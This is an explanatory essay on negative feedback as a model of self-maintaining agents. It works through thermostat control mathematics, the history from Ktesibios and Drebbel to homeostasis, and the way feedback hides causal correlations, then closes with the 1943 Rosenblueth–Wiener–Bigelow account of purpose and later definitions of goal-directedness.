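# Negative feedback as a model of self-maintaining agents

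## What it means to hold a state that would not last by itself

In negative feedback, a deviation of some quantity causes an action that reduces the deviation. Engineers build it into thermostats, aircraft and amplifiers, and physiologists find it in the regulation of body temperature and blood sugar. Since the 1940s it has also served as a simple model of agency, because the actions of a system with negative feedback keep something in a condition that would not otherwise last.

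The usual example is a heated room in winter. Suppose the air outdoors is at 0 °C and the room is at 20 °C. Heat constantly leaks out through the walls, windows and roof, and if the heater stops, the room cools to 0 °C. That is its natural equilibrium, the state it settles into when nothing controls it. With a working thermostat, the room stays near 20 °C for months, but only because the heater keeps running and adjusting its output. It produces more heat on a windy night and less when the sun comes in or guests arrive.

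### The parts of the loop

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, uses a gas furnace and a thermostat to name the parts of a feedback system. The room temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the system keeps near some value. A sensor measures it. The householder chooses the set point, or reference, which is the desired temperature. The thermostat subtracts the sensed temperature from the set point to get the error. With a set point of 20 °C and a reading of 18 °C, the error is +2 °C. The error determines the command to the furnace, which is the actuator, the device that can change the controlled variable. A disturbance is any outside influence that would change the temperature if nothing opposed it, such as a cold front or an open door. Engineers often reserve the word "controller" for the part that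 computes the command. In the wider sense that matters for questions about agency, the controller is everything that senses the temperature and acts on it, as opposed to the room.

The chapter uses the example of a house on a morning when the outdoor temperature is 50 °F (10 °C). The thermostat is set to 55 °F (13 °C) until 6 a.m., when the setting jumps to 65 °F (18 °C). The error is suddenly large, so the gas valve opens, and the furnace supplies heat much faster than the house loses it. When the temperature is slightly above the set point, the furnace shuts off and the house cools towards the outdoor temperature. When the temperature has fallen slightly below the set point, the furnace lights again, and from then on the temperature keeps rising and falling slightly around 65 °F. If the house loses more heat on the worst day of the year than the furnace can produce, the temperature falls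 whatever the thermostat setting.

The word "negative" refers to the sign of the effect that comes back round the loop. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of control, explains it with the tank of a flush toilet. When the water level drops, a float drops with it and opens a valve; water flows in, the float rises, and the valve closes. A fall in the level therefore produces, after one trip round the loop, a rise. With positive feedback the effect comes back with the same sign as the change that started it, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. A toilet tank with positive feedback would go on filling because it was already too full. (Negative feedback can go wrong as well, if the correction is too strong or comes too late.)

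A feedback loop holds its sensor's reading steady, and it controls the real temperature only as far as the sensor tracks it. Pearson points out that a thermostat near a roaring fireplace can register 68 °F while someone in the study shivers. The same chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who had orders to keep a certain reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the batch dangerously hot and the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap, which kept the reading within the limit.

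### Three ways of staying constant

Many quantities stay constant without such machinery. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is at its natural equilibrium. It stays there because it cannot reach anywhere lower, and it needs no supply of energy to do so.

In a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out, the water settles at a steady level even though nothing measures the level or adjusts the tap. Water drains faster as the tub gets deeper, because the pressure at the drain rises. The level climbs until the outflow matches the inflow, and stays there for as long as the water runs.

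The heated room is a controlled state. Like the bathtub, it needs a continual supply. The tub empties if the tap is shut off, and the room goes cold if the gas is shut off, whereas the ball stays where it is without any supply. A brief disturbance does not show how the room differs from the tub, because both recover from it, as does the ball when someone nudges it. If someone scoops a bucket of water out of the tub, the level gradually returns because the drain runs more slowly while the tap runs at the same rate. The room also recovers after a window has been open for a minute.

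A lasting change does separate the bathtub from a tank with a float valve. If the flow into the tub doubles, the water settles at a new level. The drain's outflow is roughly proportional to the square root of the depth, so the depth has to quadruple, say from 5 cm to 20 cm, before the flows match again. When the supply pressure to the tank rises, the float closes the valve a little further and the level hardly moves. A heated room without a thermostat behaves like the tub. If its heater runs at a constant rate that keeps the room 20 degrees warmer than the street, the room is at 20 °C when it is 0 °C outside and about 10 °C when it is −10 °C outside. With a thermostat, the heater produces more heat when it is colder outside, and the room stays near 20 °C.

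A deviation in the tub's level also has an effect that reduces the deviation, so the tub might well count as feedback on a broad definition. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, defines feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other, and one could describe the water and the drain that way. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted a narrower definition in 1951. According to Mayr's *The Origins of Feedback Control* (1970), it requires a feedback control system to compare one variable with another and use the difference as its means of control. This definition excludes the tub, which has no second variable to compare with its level.

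Mayr applies a similarly strict test to an English windmill of 1745. Its inventor, Edmund Lee, hung the sails on pivots and held them forward with a counterweight, so that a strong wind tilted them back and kept the mill from turning too fast. This made the speed steadier, but Mayr does not accept it as feedback control, because the mechanism responded to the force of the wind and never measured the speed. Thomas Mead's mill of 1787 passes the test because a whirling pendulum measured the rotation and adjusted the area of the sails accordingly. It is still disputed whether such tests mark a difference in kind or only a convenient line on a scale that extends down to the ball in its bowl.

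The distinction has practical consequences in physiology. Many adults keep roughly the same weight for years, and Müller, Geisler and colleagues (2018) describe rival explanations in *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*. In one, the brain receives signals from fat tissue and corrects departures from a set point, which *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation* likens to cruise control in a car. In another, weight reaches a "settling point" where intake and expenditure balance without feedback control, as the water does in the tub. A third model combines them, with an upper and a lower set point and free settling in between. Müller and colleagues find no consistent evidence of biological control in observational studies of large populations, though they allow that control may exist and that culture and a fattening environment may override it. The first two models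 are hard to tell apart because both predict that a person who diets and then stops will regain the weight, just as both the tub and the float-valve tank refill after someone scoops water out.

### Why "artificial equilibrium" is a loose term

For convenience, we can call the room at 20 °C an artificial equilibrium, meaning a steady state that continuing activity holds away from the natural equilibrium. A physicist would object to the word "equilibrium" because there is no net flow of heat or matter at thermodynamic equilibrium, while the heated room constantly loses heat and takes in the same amount on average. The physicist's term, "nonequilibrium steady state", is more accurate, but it also covers the running bathtub. It implies that a continuing supply maintains the state, without specifying whether anything controls it.

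Biologists ran into the same difficulty with living tissue. The second law of thermodynamics implies that a closed system runs down to maximum disorder, but the steady states of a living body are plainly not maximally disordered. In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (2024), the philosophers Bechtel and Bich cite the physiologist A. V. Hill, who in 1931 described the steady state of membranes and tissues as "very far from equilibrium" and thought that maintaining it required delicate governors and a continual expenditure of energy.

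The house with the gas furnace has a steady temperature only in a loose sense, because the temperature always varies slightly. In *How should we teach homeostasis*, Kuang and Naik (2026) quiz medical students on what exactly is steady about body temperature. Their answer is that the set point, the upper and lower limits, and the pattern of oscillation are steady, but the temperature itself is not.

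### From Drebbel's furnace to homeostasis

The oldest known feedback device is a water clock from Alexandria, which Mayr dates to the third century BC. The clock measured time by water trickling into a vessel, and the trickle was steady only if the water level in the tank that fed it stayed constant. Its maker, Ktesibios, put a float in the tank to reduce the inflow as the level rose.

Temperature control came much later, with Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch engineer and alchemist who worked at the English court. In the 1620s Drebbel built a furnace that regulated its own temperature. According to Francis Bacon, whose account Mayr follows, Drebbel hoped to turn base metals into gold and believed that the process needed a constant temperature for a long time. Inside the furnace sat a glass vessel of alcohol with mercury in its neck. As the furnace grew hotter, the alcohol expanded and pushed up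 the mercury, the mercury lifted a rod, and the rod closed a damper, which reduced the fire's air supply. When the furnace cooled, each step ran in reverse. The length of the rod determined the temperature at which the damper closed, which was the set point of this early thermostat. Drebbel also used the device to incubate eggs.

The historian Keller (2013), in *Re-entangling the Thermometer*, warns against reading modern control theory into Drebbel's oven and considers it anachronistic to call the oven the first feedback mechanism. She studied a description of it that survives in two late seventeenth-century German copies and is, she thinks, probably Drebbel's own. In the description, an instrument for judging heat and an instrument for governing the fire are parts of one invention. Both grew out of Drebbel's theory of winds and weather, at a time when nobody had today's concept of temperature.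 The word "thermostat" dates only from 1839, when the Scottish chemist Andrew Ure coined it in a dictionary, and radio engineers coined "feedback" around 1900.

The French physiologist Claude Bernard argued in 1878 that a free and independent life depends on a constant *milieu intérieur*, the fluids that bathe the tissues. He contrasted birds and mammals with plants, invertebrates and cold-blooded vertebrates, whose internal conditions vary with those outside. On a cold morning a lizard cools like the unheated room, and it slows down as a result.

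In 1926 the American physiologist Walter Cannon named the steady conditions of the body "homeostasis". He rejected "equilibrium" because it already had an exact meaning for simple closed systems in which known forces balance. He also chose the prefix deliberately, since *homeo* means "similar" rather than "same" and so leaves room for variation. Cannon gave the normal daily range of human body temperature as 36.3 to 37.3 °C, with danger at 42 to 43 °C, where certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. Bechtel and Bich argue that Bernard and Cannon both had in mind something broader than correcting departures from a set point.

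Cannon also argued that in an open system such as the body, "constancy is in itself evidence that agencies are acting, or ready to act" (the first of six postulates quoted in the lecture slides *Homeostasis and Cybernetics*). The bathtub weakens this inference, because it is an open system with a constant level and no such agency. But Cannon was writing about bodies made of unstable material under continual disturbance. The inference is much stronger there, since the tub would not hold its level if somebody kept turning the tap. Constancy is therefore good evidence of control when the surroundings vary.

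### The questions at issue

In 1943, Cannon's collaborator Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour in animals and machines depends on negative feedback. People agree on how a thermostat works, but they have argued ever since about how to describe it.

The thermostat brings the room to 20 °C from many starting temperatures and despite many disturbances. This looks like having a goal, but the householder chose the temperature. The furnace also burns more gas in colder weather even though there is no sensor outdoors, which raises the question of whether the loop must contain a model of the weather or the house. When a thermostat near a fireplace shuts off the heat in a cold house, people readily say that it believes the house is warm. That may be only a figure of speech, or it may be all there is to having a belief.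 A mammal that loses control of its temperature can die, and its control system dies with it, while a freezing night leaves a thermostat undamaged. If an agent must have a self that its own activity maintains, the thermostat seems to lack one.

Feedback systems also differ in where the controller is. In a house, the thermostat hangs on the wall, and anyone can remove it with a screwdriver. In a toilet tank, the float and its valve sense and act in one mechanism. In an animal, the organs that regulate temperature are themselves among the tissues that must stay warm, and it is much less clear that one could distinguish the controller from what it controls.

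## How a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C

One equation describes the heated room closely enough to show what different thermostats do with it:

C dT/dt = u − k(T − T_out)

Here T is the room temperature, T_out is the outdoor temperature, and u is the heater's output in kilowatts. The constant k is how leaky the house is, which we can take as 0.2 kW/°C, so the house loses 0.2 kW for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. C is the heat capacity, the amount of heat needed to warm the room and its contents by one degree, which we can take as 2 kWh/°C. The right-hand side is the heat coming in minus the heat leaking out, and the room warms or cools in proportion to this net heat flow.

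Suppose it is 5 °C outdoors and 20 °C in the room. The room loses 0.2 × 15 = 3 kW, so a heater that supplies 3 kW keeps it at 20 °C. If the outdoor temperature falls to −5 °C, holding 20 °C takes 5 kW. A heater stuck at 3 kW would let the room drift down to 10 °C, where the loss is 3 kW again. The drift is slow because C divided by k is 10 hours, the time the room takes to get about 63% of the way to its new resting temperature. The thermostat therefore has hours to raise the output from 3 to 5 kW, but it has no outdoor thermometer, so it has to adjust the output using the room temperature alone.

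### Switching the heater on and off

The simplest thermostat can only turn a heater on or off. It might turn a 6 kW heater on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when the room reaches 20.5 °C. The gap between these two temperatures keeps the heater from switching too often.

When it is 5 °C outdoors, the running heater supplies about 3 kW more than the room loses. This warms the room by 1.5 °C an hour, so it takes 40 minutes to go from 19.5 to 20.5 °C. With the heater off, the room loses about 3 kW and takes another 40 minutes to cool back down. The heater therefore runs half the time and supplies 3 kW on average. When it is −5 °C outdoors, the surplus is only 1 kW. The room now takes two hours to warm and 24 minutes to cool, so the heater runs 83% of the time and supplies 5 kW on average. No part of the thermostat calculates this average, which rises because the room warms more slowly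 and cools faster in colder weather.

A 6 kW heater can keep this room at most 30 degrees warmer than the air outside. At −10 °C outdoors it has to run all the time to hold 20 °C, and at −15 °C the room falls to 15 °C even with the heater on full. Engineers say the heater has saturated, and below −10 °C the room temperature follows the outdoor temperature degree for degree. Every real controller has a limit like this. *The Magic of Feedback*, an essay that explains feedback through electronics, gives the example of an amplifier, whose output cannot exceed its supply voltage.

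### Heat in proportion to the error

A heater with a variable output can avoid the constant rise and fall. In proportional control, the output is the error multiplied by a fixed number, the gain:

u = K(T_set − T)

With a set point of 20 °C and a gain K of 1 kW/°C, the heater supplies 2 kW when the room is at 18 °C and 4 kW when it is at 16 °C.

This controller cannot hold 20 °C on a cold day. At 20 °C the error is zero, so the heater supplies nothing and the room cools. It stops cooling only when the error is large enough to produce as much heat as the room is losing:

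K(T_set − T) = k(T − T_out)

If we write e for the error T_set − T, then T − T_out equals (T_set − T_out) − e, and rearranging gives

e = k(T_set − T_out) / (K + k)

When it is 5 °C outdoors, the error e is 0.2 × 15 / 1.2 = 2.5 °C, and the room settles at 17.5 °C. When it is −5 °C outdoors, e is 0.2 × 25 / 1.2, about 4.2 °C, and the room settles at 15.8 °C. Engineers call this lasting gap the steady-state error. With the controller, a fall of 10 degrees outdoors lowers the room temperature by 1.7 degrees instead of 10, but the room stays below the chosen 20 °C and its temperature still varies with the weather.

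One remedy is to add a fixed 3 kW to the formula's output. This holds the room at exactly 20 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors, but at −5 °C the room settles at 18.3 °C, and somebody has to adjust the fixed amount each time the weather changes. Another remedy is to raise the gain. With K at 10 kW/°C, the room settles at 19.7 °C when it is 5 °C outdoors and at 19.5 °C when it is −5 °C, which most people would accept. However, the 6 kW heater then reaches full power at an error of only 0.6 °C, so the system works almost like an on-off thermostat. A high gain is also dangerous if the heat arrives late.

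The most famous proportional controller is the centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines, a relative of the whirling pendulum on Mead's windmill. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) describes how it works. The engine turns a vertical spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. The faster the spindle turns, the further out and up the balls swing. The arms move a sleeve that moves a throttle valve, so the engine gets less steam when it speeds up and more when it slows down.

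Suppose a mill owner connects one more loom to the engine. The engine slows, the balls drop, and the valve opens until the extra steam matches the extra load. If the engine returned to its old speed, the balls would rise to their old height and return the valve to its old opening, which lets in too little steam for the extra loom. The engine therefore settles at a slightly lower speed, just as the room settles at a lower temperature in colder weather.

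Weinberger writes the steam's turning force as k(ω_r − ω) + b, where ω is the engine's speed, ω_r is the "desired" speed and b is a fixed amount like the extra 3 kW above. Textbooks often describe the governor as holding the speed constant, although in their own equations the speed depends on the load. The dependence is weak, but Weinberger takes it as a sign that constant speed wrongly describes what the governor achieves. Controllers that could return a quantity to the same value under different loads did not appear until the 1920s.

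### Adding up past errors

To hold 20 °C at −5 °C outdoors, the heater has to supply 5 kW while the error is zero. Its output therefore cannot depend on the present error alone. Integral control makes it depend on the error added up over time, and engineers usually combine this with a proportional term:

u = K e + K_i ∫ e dt

The sum grows while the room is too cold and shrinks while it is too warm. One hour at one degree too cold adds one degree-hour to the sum. Let K stay at 1 kW/°C and K_i be 0.2, so each degree-hour adds 0.2 kW to the output.

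Suppose the room is at 20 °C, it is 5 °C outdoors, and the integral term is supplying the necessary 3 kW. The outdoor temperature then drops suddenly to −5 °C. The room now loses 5 kW but receives only 3 kW, so it starts to cool. The proportional term responds as soon as there is an error, and the integral term climbs for as long as the room is below 20 °C. The room reaches its lowest temperature, 18.8 °C, after about three hours. After 12 hours it is within 0.3 °C of the set point, and after a day the difference is too small to measure. The integral term now supplies all 5 kW of heating. It has grown by 2 kW because the room was too cold by a total of 10 degree-hours.

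The room returns to exactly 20 °C for a reason that does not depend on these particular numbers. In a steady state, both the room temperature and the heater's output are constant. If the error were constant but not zero, the integral term would keep growing or shrinking, and the output would change with it. The error in a steady state must therefore be zero. Lecture slides from Lund University give a short proof along these lines under the heading "The Amazing Property of Integral Action".

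The house's leakiness, its heat capacity and the outdoor temperature play no part in the argument. The room would end up at 20 °C even if half the insulation were missing or the heater gave 20% less than its label promised, as long as the heater had enough power. Åström and Hägglund (2019) point out that the result holds for nonlinear processes as well, provided that a steady state exists. *The Magic of Feedback* describes a similar effect in amplifiers. If engineers put a powerful but badly distorting transistor stage inside a feedback loop, the loop feeds it a signal distorted in the opposite way, and a clean signal comes out. Nothing in the circuit describes the distortion. (Some control theorists nevertheless regard an integral term as a model of the disturbance.)

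An integral term on its own performs poorly because it replaces a lasting error with a slow, oscillating response, according to the lecture notes *PI control*. If we remove the proportional term from the room's controller and allow it a heater slightly larger than 6 kW, the room falls to 17.5 °C, rises to about 21.5 °C ten hours later, and keeps swinging with a period of about 20 hours as the swings slowly shrink. The room overshoots because the integral term grows the whole time the room is below 20 °C, so the heater's output peaks just as the room gets back to 20 °C.

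Saturation causes a different problem, which engineers call windup. During a long cold spell at −15 °C, the heater might run at full power while the room stays at 15 °C. The error is 5 °C, so every day adds 120 degree-hours to the sum and 24 kW to the calculated output, but the heater can't supply any of that extra power. When mild weather returns, the heater stays on full power and the room climbs well past 20 °C, because only a long period above that temperature can bring the sum back down. A textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University describes one cure, an extra loop around the integrator that acts only when the heater is at its limit and gradually reduces the accumulated sum.

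### When the correction comes late

In all these calculations the heat reaches the room at once. Heating pipes under a thick concrete floor work differently, since the heat may take hours to come through. To see what a delay does, we can go back to the proportional controller with a gain of 1 kW/°C. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is above its resting temperature, and let τ be the delay. If we ignore the way the heat loss changes as the room warms and cools, the equation becomes

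dx/dt = −(K/C) x(t − τ)

where K/C is 0.5 per hour. The heat arriving now corresponds to the error τ hours ago.

With no delay, any deviation shrinks smoothly to zero. If the delay is long, the floor can still be giving off heat from when the room was cold as the room warms past its resting temperature. The room overshoots, the controller cuts the heat, and the cut takes effect when the room is already cooling.

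The borderline case is an oscillation that neither grows nor dies away. Suppose the temperature follows a sine wave. It rises fastest as it passes its resting value, a quarter of a cycle after its lowest point, so the extra heat must be greatest then to keep the wave going. The controller calls for the most heat when the room is coldest, so the delay must be a quarter of a cycle. The strength of the correction determines the length of the cycle. A sine wave with angular frequency ω has a maximum rate of change of ω times its amplitude, and the correction supplies at most 0.5 times the amplitude per hour, so ω is 0.5 per hour. The cycle therefore lasts 2π/0.5 = 12.6 hours, and the delay is 3.1 hours.

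The swings die away if the delay is shorter than about three hours, but with a longer delay each swing is larger than the one before, even though the controller pushes against every deviation it measures. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives a rough rule for a controller that obeys the same equation: it is stable only if the gain is below about one divided by the delay, which allows a delay of two hours for this room. The exact limit is π/2 times as long, or about 3.1 hours. Including the change in heat loss raises the limit to about 3.6 hours, because a warmer room loses more heat, which damps the swings a little.

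The higher the gain, the shorter the delay must be for the loop to stay stable. At 10 kW/°C, which kept the room within half a degree of 20 °C, the limit is about 19 minutes. With a longer delay, the temperature swings grow, but in practice they stop growing once the heater is alternating between full power and off.

Engineers often add a third term that depends on how fast the error is changing. This term extrapolates the current trend in a straight line, so the controller can turn the heater down before the room reaches the set point, though Åström and Hägglund warn that a noisy signal is difficult to extrapolate. The three terms together make a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. Their educated guess is that engineers install billions of PID loops every year.

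### Why a heater can seem to do nothing

Suppose the thermostat has integral action and works well, and the weather changes slowly. The heater's output is then always very close to what 20 °C requires, which is 0.2 × (20 − T_out) kW, where T_out is the outdoor temperature in °C. Every day for a winter, someone who has never heard of heaters reads three instruments, which show the outdoor temperature, the heater's output and the room temperature. The heater supplies 3 kW when it is 5 °C outdoors, 4 kW at 0 °C and 5 kW at −5 °C. The room is at 20 °C every time, apart from tiny fluctuations.

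In these records, the heater's output and the outdoor temperature have a correlation of almost −1. The room temperature correlates with neither. The observer may well conclude that neither the weather nor the heater affects the room, though both affect it strongly. If the observer then turned off the heater to save fuel on a day when it was −5 °C outdoors, the room would be below freezing 24 hours later.

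Economists know this puzzle as Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature in a room without a thermostat, and later inflation to the temperature in the same room with a fairly good one. In his analogy, the quantity of money is the heater, the price level is the room temperature, and the weather is mainly the velocity of money, the rate at which money changes hands. The Federal Reserve held monetary growth to 3.2% a year while velocity was rising, from 1988 to 1997, and let money grow by 7.5% a year while velocity was falling afterwards. Prices stayed fairly steady throughout. Friedman found this impressive because a change in monetary growth takes about two years to affect prices much, and a long delay makes any feedback loop hard to control.

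According to *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017), the economist Nick Rowe popularised the thermostat as a general lesson about correlation and causation. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, Rowe imagines an econometrician who studies a well-heated house and decides that burning oil has no effect on the indoor temperature. By the same reasoning, the one strong correlation in the data, between burning oil and cold weather, might mean that burning oil makes the weather colder. The American Prospect quotes another of Rowe's examples, in which a passenger who knows nothing about cars watches the driver move the pedal up and down on a hilly road while the speed stays constant.

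Imperfect control can mislead an observer even more. With the proportional controller, the room is at 17.5 °C when the heater supplies 2.5 kW and at 15.8 °C when it supplies 4.2 kW. The room is always colder when the heater supplies more heat, so an observer who trusted the correlation would think that the heater cools the room.

These examples matter to statisticians because many methods for finding causes in observational data assume faithfulness, which Kennaway sums up as "no causation without correlation". Faithfulness fails when two influences cancel exactly, as the cold and the heating do in the room, but the usual defence is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. *A general framework for cyclic and fine-tuned causal models* (2021) classes the ideal thermostat as fine-tuned because some of its variables are uncorrelated despite being causally linked.

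Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, turned the puzzle into an exercise for students. Let X be the outdoor temperature, Y the indoor temperature and C the amount of cooling, with heating counted as negative cooling. Every morning Shalizi measures the outdoor temperature and chooses C. The equations are

C = a + bX + ε₁

Y = X − C + ε₂

where ε₁ stands for slips in measuring and adjusting, and ε₂ for random fluctuations in the house. To keep Y at y₀ on average whatever the weather, Shalizi has to set b = 1 and a = −y₀. Substituting these values gives Y = y₀ − ε₁ + ε₂. The outdoor temperature has dropped out, so it has no correlation with the indoor temperature.

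A regression of Y on both X and C still correctly shows that the weather and the cooling have equal and opposite effects. This works because Shalizi sometimes slips, setting the system slightly differently on two mornings with the same weather, and the difference shows up indoors. In the room with the 6 kW heater, half a kilowatt too much would eventually raise the temperature by 2.5 °C. Without these small accidental experiments, C would be an exact function of X, and no amount of data could separate their effects. The cancellation must also be exact, because with b = 0.999 the outdoor temperature no longer drops out.

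Shalizi's controller differs from a thermostat in that it responds to the weather and never measures the room. Kennaway's paper shows that real feedback is much harder on the statistician. Kennaway simulated an integral controller whose output adds to a randomly varying disturbance, and the sum of the two is the controlled variable. The controller senses only this sum. It kept the controlled variable about 23 times steadier than the disturbance, with these correlations:

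| Pair | Does one directly cause the other? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Controlled variable and controller's output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controller's output | No | −0.999 |

In a run of this length, a correlation below about 0.05 cannot be distinguished from zero. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable. That variable correlates with neither the disturbance nor the output, yet the output mirrors the disturbance almost perfectly. In the room, the weather causes tiny temperature errors, and the integral term adds them up into a large change in heating.

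The correlation between an integral controller's output and the controlled variable is zero because the error determines only how fast the output changes, not how high it is. The heater passes through 4 kW on the way up when the room is slightly too cold, and on the way down when the room is slightly too warm. Over a winter that begins and ends at the same output, these errors balance. Kennaway proves more generally that any smoothly varying quantity that returns to its starting value has zero correlation with its own rate of change.

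The integral controller reaches the right output over a wide range of gains, so its success does not depend on coincidence, whereas Shalizi's rule cancels the weather only if b is exactly right. Collecting more data does not restore the missing correlations. Correlations are easier to interpret in a passive system, such as a ball in a bowl. If someone pushes the ball slowly enough, its position and the force pulling it back both vary in proportion to the push, so the correlations match the causes.

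Shalizi's regression is also less help here. Kennaway split the disturbance into a part that an observer could measure and an unmeasured part that made up only a tenth of the variance. The controlled variable is the sum of the output and both parts of the disturbance, but its correlation with the sum of the output and the measured part was only 0.13. The controller had offset both parts, so the controlled variable moved much less than the unmeasured part did.

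Economists had made a similar point long before Friedman wrote about thermostats. McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, trace it at least to Kareken and Solow's 1963 critique of Friedman's evidence that money affects income. McLeay and Tenreyro apply it to the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to rise when the economy runs above its normal capacity. This relation has become hard to find in national data, and some economists think it has weakened or disappeared. In McLeay and Tenreyro's model, the relation always holds, but a central bank that sets policy well offsets changes in demand, and when costs push up prices, it accepts some lost output to limit inflation. These responses hide the relation in the data and can reverse its sign.

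McLeay and Tenreyro address this by studying local variation, which the controller cannot offset. A central bank sets one policy for the whole country, so it cannot offset what happens in a single city, much as a thermostat in the hall cannot correct a draught in one bedroom. Using data from American metropolitan areas, they find a short-run slope at least twice as large as any of their national estimates. This supports their explanation for the United States, but it does not show that a controller is behind every missing correlation, since most uncorrelated pairs of variables have no causal connection either.

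These cases can be told apart with the test for the controlled variable, which Kennaway recommends and which comes from William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology. The experimenter disturbs a quantity and checks whether it changes as much as expected. If somebody leaves a 1 kW fan heater running in the room on a cold day, the temperature should eventually rise by 5 °C if nothing controls it. With a good thermostat, the temperature hardly changes, and the main heater's output falls by 1 kW. The unexpected steadiness suggests that something is controlling the temperature, and the fall in output shows where to look for the controller. The disturbance must be small enough for the system to counteract, because a 10 kW fan heater would warm the room despite the thermostat.

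It can be hard to find out exactly what a controller senses. A thermostat responds only to its own temperature, which a candle, a crowd of guests or a warm day can raise. In Kennaway's example, a candle near the thermostat has the same effect as a roaring fireplace, and an observer who noticed that the furnace burned less whenever the candle was lit might wrongly look for a candle detector.

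## The view that purpose is the correction of error

A teleological explanation explains something by its purpose, as when someone says that a plant grows leaves to catch light. Many scientists distrusted such explanations because they seemed to make the future cause the past. If a torpedo turns left because it is going to hit a ship a minute later, the cause comes after its effect. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, kept the idea of purpose but dropped the backward causation. On their account, a target-seeking torpedo turns left because it is now receiving a signal from the ship on its left. Likewise, a furnace lights at eight o'clock because the room is at 18 °C and the thermostat is set to 20 °C, regardless of what the temperature will be at nine.

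### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, not what is inside the object. They called any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings "behaviour", which covers a falling stone as well as a hunting cat. They then divided behaviour step by step.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive because all its energy comes from the thrower. A soaring bird is passive too, since it only steers while the wind supplies the energy.

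Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague, but thought that voluntary action made the concept of purpose unavoidable. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water chooses that purpose, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. They suggested that physiologists had learned so little about voluntary action from stimulating the motor regions of the brain because the stimulation triggers a movement but not a purpose.

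Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is useful because it has no goal. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's own movement doesn't tend towards any final condition, and if someone sets it ten minutes fast, it stays ten minutes fast. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo, by contrast, is purposeful in itself, and engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines. By this criterion, a clock that corrects itself from a radio time signal would also be purposeful, even though it looks like an ordinary clock.

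Rosenblueth and colleagues then divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal guide the action as it happens. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for nerve impulses to travel from its eye to its brain and muscles in time to correct the movement, whereas the torpedo corrects its course all the way. They also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to exclude the snake's strike. They probably meant that the snake needs a signal from the frog at some time, if only before it strikes. They reserved "teleological" for behaviour with continuous feedback.

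Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat makes a first-order prediction by running towards where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. A bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, since a scent carries information only about place, not time. An ordinary thermostat would be non-predictive, like the amoeba. A PID controller, whose derivative term extrapolates the current trend, might just qualify as predictive.

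Teleology thus came to mean control by the error. In this sense it is compatible with determinism, since a torpedo can be teleological while obeying deterministic laws. Such control can also fail by overcorrecting. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way, and miss the light, much as the room with the slow concrete floor swings further and further from 20 °C. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

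They concluded that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and living things, however complex. The two differ greatly in materials and energy use, but they had so far found no difference in kind.

### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers in the following decades tried to state what goal-directed systems have in common without mentioning goals. The best-known attempts are by Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), R. B. Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961). In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) reduces their shared idea to two definitions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches it from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, so that it stays on its path to the outcome. A disturbance is whatever would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate.

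The heated room meets both conditions unless it is too cold outdoors for the heater to keep up. Tugby's example is a falcon, which heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course when the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way. Nagel's is the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. Nagel also required a certain independence among the parts of the system, to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

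If the definitions succeed, they explain goals in purely causal terms, and they may explain biological functions too. On Nagel's view, shivering has the function of warming the body because it contributes to the body's goal of staying at about 37 °C.

These definitions do not refer to a system's history. A thermostat that came together by accident in a scrapyard would be as goal-directed as one from a factory. Nor does a designer's intention determine a device's goal. Tugby cites Wiener and Rosenblueth's example of a weapon whose organisation directs it at innocent victims, against its designer's wishes. Leaving the designer out also avoids explaining one kind of purpose by another, since an intention is itself directed at a goal.

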